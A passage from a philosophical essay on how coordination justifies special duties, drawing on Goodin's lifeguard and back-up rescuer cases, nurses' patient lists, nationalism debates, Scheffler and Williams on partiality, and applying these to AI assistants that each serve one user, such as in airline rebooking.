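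Impartial agents are therefore willing to help, but they still don't know whether someone else will. If extra calls had no downside, impartial neighbours would all ring and the problem would disappear. The problem remains when extra help is wasteful, and is much worse when extra help does harm, as on Goodin's beach.

### Letting others do their duty

The risk of harm is a reason to leave the lifeguard alone while she is working. In *The Duty to Let Others Do Their Duty*, Goodin (2020) argues more generally that people have a duty to refrain from otherwise permissible acts that would make it significantly harder for someone else to carry out a duty to a third person.

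Goodin gives two reasons for this duty. It is ordinarily good that duties get done, and doing one's duty is valuable in itself as an exercise of moral agency. The second reason explains why a bather shouldn't take over whenever he could do the job slightly more easily. Agents who cared only about the swimmer's survival would give the second reason no weight, but they would still have a reason not to take over, because they might cause a collision.

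Goodin thinks we owe this duty mainly to the person who needs help. He compares it to contract law, under which a customer can sue an outsider who improperly stops a supplier from delivering. A bather who blocks the lifeguard's path likewise wrongs the swimmer above all. If the lifeguard does nothing, others no longer help the swimmer by standing back, which helps explain why she can't invoke the duty to keep them away.

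Outsiders can let someone do her duty and still tell her to do it. If Tom owes Dick $100, it would be officious of Harry, who has nothing to do with the loan, to demand that Tom repay it. Goodin thinks outsiders may insist when more is at stake. As the stakes rise further, they may have a duty to insist, then to help, and perhaps finally to do the job themselves. On a beach, a bather might go through all these stages in a few seconds. Shouting at the lifeguard first takes little time and also alerts everyone else.

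A bather may take over roughly when Goodin's earlier exception for "clear and gross incompetence" applies. The incompetence has to be gross because interference does so much harm, and clear because so many people are judging it, which invites the unilateralist's curse. If each of 200 bathers has an independent 1% chance of wrongly thinking that a good lifeguard needs replacing, the chance that at least one goes in is about 87%. Bathers can avoid most of these mistakes by acting only on failures that everyone can see. But if the lifeguard collapses in front of them, all 200 will know at the same moment that she can't make the rescue, and they may all go in.

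### When the duty falls back on everyone

Goodin proposes specifying back-up responsibilities, so that everyone knows who must act if the person first responsible doesn't. In his view, these apply whatever the reason for the failure, whether a lifeguard is asleep, drunk or ill.

Goodin also considers people who never had anyone assigned to them. If a clerical error leaves a hospital patient off every doctor's list, that patient becomes the "residual responsibility" of all the hospital's doctors. A doctor may concentrate on her own patients only on the assumption that every other patient has a doctor too. He draws the same conclusion about refugees, and thinks it would be wrong for a state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have no state to speak for them. Similarly, bathers who want to swim without watching for people in trouble have a duty to appoint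 a lifeguard.

Residual responsibility ensures that someone still has a duty to the forgotten patient. But on its own it returns the agents to their position before anyone was appointed, without settling who should act. This may not matter much in a hospital, where doctors tend to pass the bed one at a time and the first to notice the mistake can take on the patient by writing her name on the chart. On the beach, the duty falls on hundreds of people at once, and they will crowd in again unless they know who is next. Relief agencies try to avoid a similar gap by naming a provider of last resort.

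### Must those who did their share do more?

Back-ups may also feel that they have already done enough. Suppose five people are drowning and five rescuers each ought to save one, but four of the rescuers refuse. Philosophers including Liam Murphy, Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska have debated whether the fifth must save more than one person.

Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, argues that the duty to rescue first falls on the whole group, which has to divide it fairly. Each member then owes her fair share as a matter of justice, so others may force her to do it and the victim can complain if she doesn't. But she does not also owe the shares of those who refuse. Miller compares this to Ben and Charles, who accidentally damage a car they borrowed. If Ben won't pay his half of the repair bill, Charles doesn't owe it.

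Miller accepts that the fifth rescuer may have a humanitarian duty to save the others if she can do so at reasonable cost. In general, though, nobody may force her to, and those she leaves can't say she wronged them. He gives a similar account of a lifeguard who won't move until he has finished his beer and sandwich. A bather who goes in his place acts on a humanitarian duty. She could have forced him to go and can demand compensation for her costs, but he has no such rights against her.

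Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts that it is unfair to leave one person with extra work but blames the people who refuse to help. They wrong both the victims and the rescuer who has to do more because of them. Finley holds that the rescuer must still do at least some of the extra work, and attributes to Karnein the view that the unfairness doesn't weaken her duty but counts against those who refused, for example when deciding what compensation they owe her. Murphy, however, thinks that nobody ever has to do more than they would if everyone did their part.

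Finley's position seems better. It explains why the bather can demand compensation from the lifeguard, and it doesn't imply that four people whom a rescuer could have saved without undue sacrifice have no complaint against her. Miller replies that nothing singles out one rescuer as responsible for all five victims when others are equally close. But once the others have turned away, she is in much the same position as Goodin's lone bystander, whose responsibility follows from the facts alone.

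People who refuse to help may also try to use each other as an excuse. In one of Finley's cases, six children are drowning and three swimmers can each save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, while Smith and Jones do nothing. Smith points out that even if he had saved some, Jones would still have saved none, so the first swimmer would still have had to save three. Jones can say the same about Smith. Finley answers that both contributed to the extra burden, just as every vote for a winning candidate contributes to the victory even if no single vote was decisive. Goodin, in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, argues that in a joint venture, other people's unwillingness can excuse someone only if she was genuinely willing to do her own part. Two unwilling people therefore can't excuse each other.

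Unfairness can also affect how long the help lasts. Finley describes how the Italian navy began a rescue programme after a migrant boat sank off Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300 people. The programme was credited with some 200,000 rescues in a year. Italy then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Critics faulted the EU operation that replaced the programme for concentrating on border control.

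Agents with a single impartial aim would have much less to argue about. Miller's four rescuers are able to help but choose not to, whereas impartial agents would fail to help only if they were unable to or made a mistake. If one of five impartial rescuers got cramp, the other four would have to settle which of them should make the extra rescue, which is another coordination problem.

### A ranked list with time limits

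The bathers can settle this beforehand by ranking the back-ups. Suppose the lifeguard is first, the woman in the red cap is second and the man beside her is third. Somebody blows a whistle when a swimmer is in trouble. If the lifeguard hasn't set off within 10 seconds of the whistle, the woman goes, and if neither has set off within 20 seconds, the man goes. As before, a rescuer needs 40 seconds to reach a swimmer who may go under after 60, so even the third arrives in time.

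If the lifeguard and each back-up independently have a 10% chance of failing to set off, the chance that nobody goes falls from 10% with the lifeguard alone to 1% with one back-up and 0.1% with two. Nine times out of ten the list causes no delay, and the average delay is about one second.

The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that people will do less if they know others have a duty to cover for them. Finley replies that people who did less would still be in the wrong, but leaves open whether they would do less. Even if Cohen is right, a back-up may be worthwhile. If having one made the lifeguard so careless that she failed 20% of the time instead of 10%, she and the woman in the red cap would both fail only 2% of the time.

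The right time limit depends on how long a competent rescuer takes to start. With a limit of five seconds, five people could have a turn, but a good lifeguard who took seven seconds to climb down from her chair might collide with the second rescuer. With a limit of 30 seconds, collisions would be rare, but the second rescuer would arrive ten seconds too late. Teams of AI agents face the same choice when they decide how long to wait for a slow member.

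The list also needs a test of failure that everyone can apply. Bathers can all see whether the lifeguard has set off, but they may disagree about whether she is swimming well enough. If she gets into trouble later, she can raise an arm, as Sam did. When a turn passes to the next person, it has to pass completely. If the lifeguard wakes up after the woman in the red cap has gone in, the lifeguard should stay out and leave the rescue to her.

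The figure of 0.1% depends on the three failing independently, but glare on the water might hide the swimmer from all of them. Suppose each still fails 10% of the time, and half of those failures come from a cause that stops all three at once. Then nobody goes in about 5% of cases, which is 50 times as often as before. Adding seven more back-ups with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

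Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share weaknesses. If one copy misreads an instruction, its back-ups may misread it too, and so may not notice the mistake. Consistent with this, Pitre and colleagues found that teams of identical models had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams.

A back-up with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than another good back-up with the same ones. Someone watching from the pier, where there is no glare, might fail half the time for unrelated reasons. Adding her to the end of the list would still halve the chance that nobody goes, from 5% to 2.5%.

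## How much loyalty to particular people does coordination justify?

The watcher on the pier is useful because of where she stands, so anyone else standing there would do just as well. People usually expect more from a doctor, a friend or a parent, who is supposed to be loyal to them in particular. The coordination argument may justify some special duties without justifying that loyalty.

Suppose a flood has cut off a town. Two nurses, Leila and Marcus, take medicine to 40 housebound people, and each has a list of 20. Mrs Okafor is on Leila's list and Mr Lund is on Marcus's. Leila's loyalty could take four forms. She could visit the people on her own list first. She could leave the people on Marcus's list to him. She could give Mrs Okafor's interests more weight than Mr Lund's. She could care about Mrs Okafor for her own sake, so that she would mind if another nurse took over, even one who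 looked after Mrs Okafor just as well.

### What coordination needs

Coordination needs the first two forms of loyalty. If the nurses called at any house they passed, Mrs Okafor might get two doses of the same drug. If they left each other's patients alone but didn't put their own first, Leila might spend the morning clearing mud from the road while her patients waited and Marcus stayed away from them. He can safely ignore Mrs Okafor only if he can count on Leila to see her. This would be true even if both nurses knew everything about all 40 patients and cared about them equally. Both forms have exceptions, since Marcus should step in if Leila falls ill.

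Leila can coordinate with Marcus by keeping to her own list of patients, as a police officer keeps to her sector, without giving those patients' interests extra weight. Extra weight can even make coordination harder. Suppose a spare generator arrives, and both nurses know that it would do 8 units of good for Marcus's patient Mr Lund and 6 for Leila's patient Mrs Okafor. If they count everyone equally, they will agree to give it to Mr Lund. If each counts their own patients double, Leila will put Mrs Okafor ahead by 12 to 8, and Marcus will put Mr Lund ahead by 16 to 6. They will then disagree about what to do, even though they agree about the facts.

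Coordination also doesn't require Leila to care about Mrs Okafor for her own sake. A nurse who felt nothing for her patients but never missed a visit would give Marcus all the assurance he needs. Affection may make her better at the job. Goodin thinks the community should assign people who enjoy helping one another to each other if they would carry out general duties better, but only because that is the best way to get the duties done. This may be an important reason for human nurses, but it is limit-based.

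### Who should look after whom?

Coordination seldom requires Mrs Okafor to be Leila's patient rather than Marcus's. There are about 138 billion ways to give 20 of the 40 people to Leila and the rest to Marcus. Most would involve a lot of unnecessary walking, but many would be nearly as good as the best. If the nurses are equally skilled and start from the same place, they could swap their entire lists without making anyone worse off.

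The nurses' manager can also move Mrs Okafor to Marcus's list whenever that would work better. Suppose a bridge reopens and the move would now save ten minutes of walking a day. If Leila needs an hour to explain Mrs Okafor's medicines to Marcus, the move will have made up that time after six days. Goodin says that reallocation is "always a live issue" when responsibilities have this basis. But a friend shouldn't hand Mrs Okafor on to somebody else just to save ten minutes a day.

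Even this limited loyalty means Leila can't drop Mrs Okafor for being difficult or taking up too much time. Goodin argues that states, too, are "stuck with the charges assigned to them", including citizens who will always cost more than they contribute. A state that expelled them would be shirking its assigned responsibility.

### When may an agent press a charge's claims?

Taking sides can help even when everyone's interests count equally. Suppose the manager has to decide who gets the generator and has never met either patient. If Leila makes the best honest case for Mrs Okafor and Marcus does the same for Mr Lund, the manager may learn more than she would from one neutral summary. Each nurse argues as if their own patient mattered more, but the manager still weighs both equally. This reason for taking sides, like the case for rival lawyers in court, is mostly limit-based.

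According to Goodin, an agent may advocate for the person in its care only if everyone has a competent protector. Suppose 12 people need generators, the manager has six to give out, and nurses speak for only ten of the people. If the manager relies on what the nurses tell her, the other two will probably get nothing, however badly off they are, and their chances get worse the harder the nurses argue.

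Goodin applies the same condition to lawyers, who may fight as hard as possible for their clients only if everyone has a lawyer. He also points out that, under international law, people mistreated by a foreign state typically have no right to protest to it themselves. They have to ask their own government to protest for them, so a stateless person has nobody to ask.

A protector who can't do the job doesn't satisfy the condition. Goodin thought the world's division into states fell so far short of it that it was "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to give priority to the claims of one's compatriots. His account therefore explains why governments look after their own citizens first, but it also implies that much of the favouritism they actually show is wrong.

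### The badly off in charge of the badly off

According to Seven's *David Miller's Nationalism* (2017), the political philosopher David Miller, who defends the moral importance of nationality, thought the comparison with a lifeguard failed at this point because states are not equally able to protect their citizens. Bathers have good reason to get out of a lifeguard's way, since towns don't choose lifeguards arbitrarily and the swimmer is likely to be safest in the lifeguard's hands. Miller asked why anyone who took a global perspective would make Somalis responsible for the rights and welfare of other Somalis. Goodin summarized an earlier version of the objection as a complaint that it is wrong to put the badly off in charge of the badly off and the well off in charge of the well off.

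Goodin replied that this was a criticism of existing boundaries "from within my model". If the purpose of assigning people to states is to have them looked after, each state needs enough resources to do it. When some states have far too few resources for the people assigned to them, Goodin calls for a reallocation, and he wants states that still can't cope to be reorganised or given help. Similarly, if Leila had five boxes of medicine for her 20 patients and Marcus had 35 for his, someone should move 15 boxes from Marcus to Leila, and the patient lists could stay as they are.

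Other critics said that, by this reasoning, a poor state might offer to become a rich country's colony. Goodin answered that this would follow only if its citizens had no strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power would protect them rather than exploit them. He suspected that people find the idea absurd because they doubt that both conditions hold.

Goodin's reply defends the coordination argument well, but it means the argument can't justify the loyalty that people in rich countries now show each other. Miller wanted to justify at least some of that loyalty. As Seven explains, Miller held that a group can give rise to special duties if its members' relationship is valuable in itself, essentially involves duties and isn't inherently unjust, and he thought nations met these conditions. He added that a nation couldn't work as a national community does if its members supported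 it only for its benefits.

That may well be true of people, who often need a sense of belonging before they will make sacrifices for strangers. Agents who already cared equally about everyone wouldn't need that sense of belonging. Seven considers whether Miller could object that Goodin's account gives people too little motive to share their wealth. Seven answers that this would change the subject from what justifies special duties to what motivates people to fulfil them.

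### Duties that nobody handed out

Miller's account of nations is one version of a wider view that some special duties don't come from general duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Samuel Scheffler's argument for this view: we have good reason to value certain relationships for themselves and not just for what they bring us. Valuing a friendship in this way partly means seeing it as a source of special duties, so anyone with good reason to value a friendship this way has good reason to think she has those duties. If Leila and Mrs Okafor are old friends, then on this view Leila's duty to keep her company comes from their friendship, not from a duty of the whole town that somebody assigned to Leila.

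One objection in the encyclopedia is that it isn't clear which relationships create duties. Suppose some neighbours start a reading group and declare that everyone in their part of town is a member. A well-read resident might have good reason to value belonging to it, since she and the others would benefit, but she hardly seems to neglect a duty by staying at home. Scheffler's argument therefore needs a way to rule out this sort of membership. The example casts much less doubt on the duties of friends.

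In *Love as valuing a relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny similarly argued that loving someone involves valuing one's relationship with that person, and that the relationship is itself a reason for the love. This helps explain why people don't regard those they love as replaceable. If Mrs Okafor's wit were Leila's only reason for loving her, Leila would have at least as much reason to love a wittier neighbour.

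Coordination, by contrast, gives Leila no reason to object to a substitute who does the job equally well. A rough test of whether the coordination argument covers a duty is whether somebody else could take it over without loss. Marcus can take over bringing Mrs Okafor's medicines, but he can't replace Leila as her oldest friend. If the manager moves Mrs Okafor to his list, Leila should stop bringing the medicines, though she still has a reason to visit for tea.

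Scheffler also discusses what he calls the distributive objection, that special duties give more to people who already have friends and relations, even when outsiders need help more. Under an assignment, Leila can tell Mr Lund that she isn't neglecting him by keeping to her own list, because Marcus is visiting him. She can say this only because Goodin's condition holds and Mr Lund has a competent nurse of his own. If duties rested only on friendship, no one could give that answer to a man without friends. Scheffler may still be right about what friends owe each other, but a town can't rely on friendship to get medicine to everyone.

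### One thought too many

Goodin retells a case from the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin. Your house is on fire, and you have time to rescue only one of the two people inside, a great public benefactor or your mother. Godwin would have saved the benefactor, and asked "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'" that could justify doing otherwise. Few people have agreed with him. But coordination can't explain why you should save your mother, because you are acting alone, as Bloggs was with his $100.

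In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams argued that the man has "one thought too many" if he reasons that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife. She might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. She would presumably be more disappointed if he saved her because the moral community had made her his responsibility.

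According to The New York Review of Books, Williams was sceptical of moral theory in general and questioned the idea of a "moral point of view" from which people set aside their own aims and commitments.

A defender of impartial morality can reply that the husband doesn't need the extra thought. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that people who want the best results have reason to develop the partial feelings that friendship and love require, even though these feelings will sometimes lead them to do slightly less good. On this view, the husband should simply go to his wife. But according to the encyclopedia, which draws on Richard Arneson, Railton's theory still classes the less beneficial acts as wrong, even if nobody should be blamed for them. Most people don't think being a good friend regularly involves doing wrong.

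Williams seems right about husbands and wives, but his objection has little force against most assigned responsibilities. A lifeguard can reasonably think "It's my job," and the swimmer has no reason to be hurt by it. Goodin accepted in a footnote, citing Williams, that the strongest arguments for partiality concern people's need to build their sense of who they are around particular people and projects. He thought these arguments applied most strongly to personal ties, and only very weakly, if at all, to a shared nationality.

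### One AI agent for each user

An AI agent that serves a single user has an assignment much like Leila's list. How much loyalty to that user coordination justifies depends on whether helping them can interfere with helping another agent's user.

Suppose an airline cancels a flight with 180 passengers and has 180 seats left, 45 on each of four later flights. Every passenger has an AI assistant that can make bookings. If each assistant tried to rebook all the passengers, the airline would receive 32,400 requests, and many of them would undo each other. If each assistant books one seat for its own user and leaves the other bookings alone, 180 requests are enough. Coordination is a strong reason here for the same two forms of loyalty as in the nurses' case.

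Coordination doesn't support the other two. Everyone can get home, but only 45 people can take the first flight. Joel wants to be back for dinner, while Amara has an operation in the morning. Joel's assistant can ask for a seat on the first flight and truthfully give his reason, but coordination gives it no reason to give his dinner more weight than her operation. Joel may have other grounds for expecting it to take his side, such as a promise from the company that sold it to him that it would always put him first. Such a promise would create a separate duty, but it wouldn't entitle the assistant to lie for him or cancel Amara's booking.

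Suppose that 20 of the passengers have no assistant, and the airline gives seats to whoever asks first. The assistants will fill the first flight within seconds, while those 20 are queuing at the desk. Goodin's condition isn't met, so the assistants aren't justified in simply pressing for whatever their users want. But Joel's assistant can't fix this by holding back, because another assistant would take the seat for its own user. The airline is better placed to act. It could reserve five of the 45 seats for those 20 passengers, which is their proportional share, or lend each of them an assistant as good as everyone else's, since a much slower one wouldn't be a competent protector.

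In other cases the tasks don't affect each other. Rosa's assistant is helping her write to a bereaved cousin, and Ken's is helping him practise Portuguese, so neither assistant can obstruct the other. Rosa settled which of them should answer her when she asked it for help. A single agent could have served both users, or the two assistants could swap users halfway through if they passed on their notes, without causing any of the problems coordination is meant to prevent. Coordination therefore gives each assistant almost no reason to be loyal to its particular user here.

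Rosa may still want an assistant that is loyal to her. It may know how she writes, she may rely on it to keep what she says about her family private, and she may have grown attached to it. These can all be good reasons, but they don't depend on coordination, because they would apply just as much if hers were the only AI agent in the world.

Even these two tasks could interfere with each other if both assistants ran on the same overloaded computers. Somebody would then have to decide whose request went first, and the need to coordinate would give both assistants a reason to respect that order.
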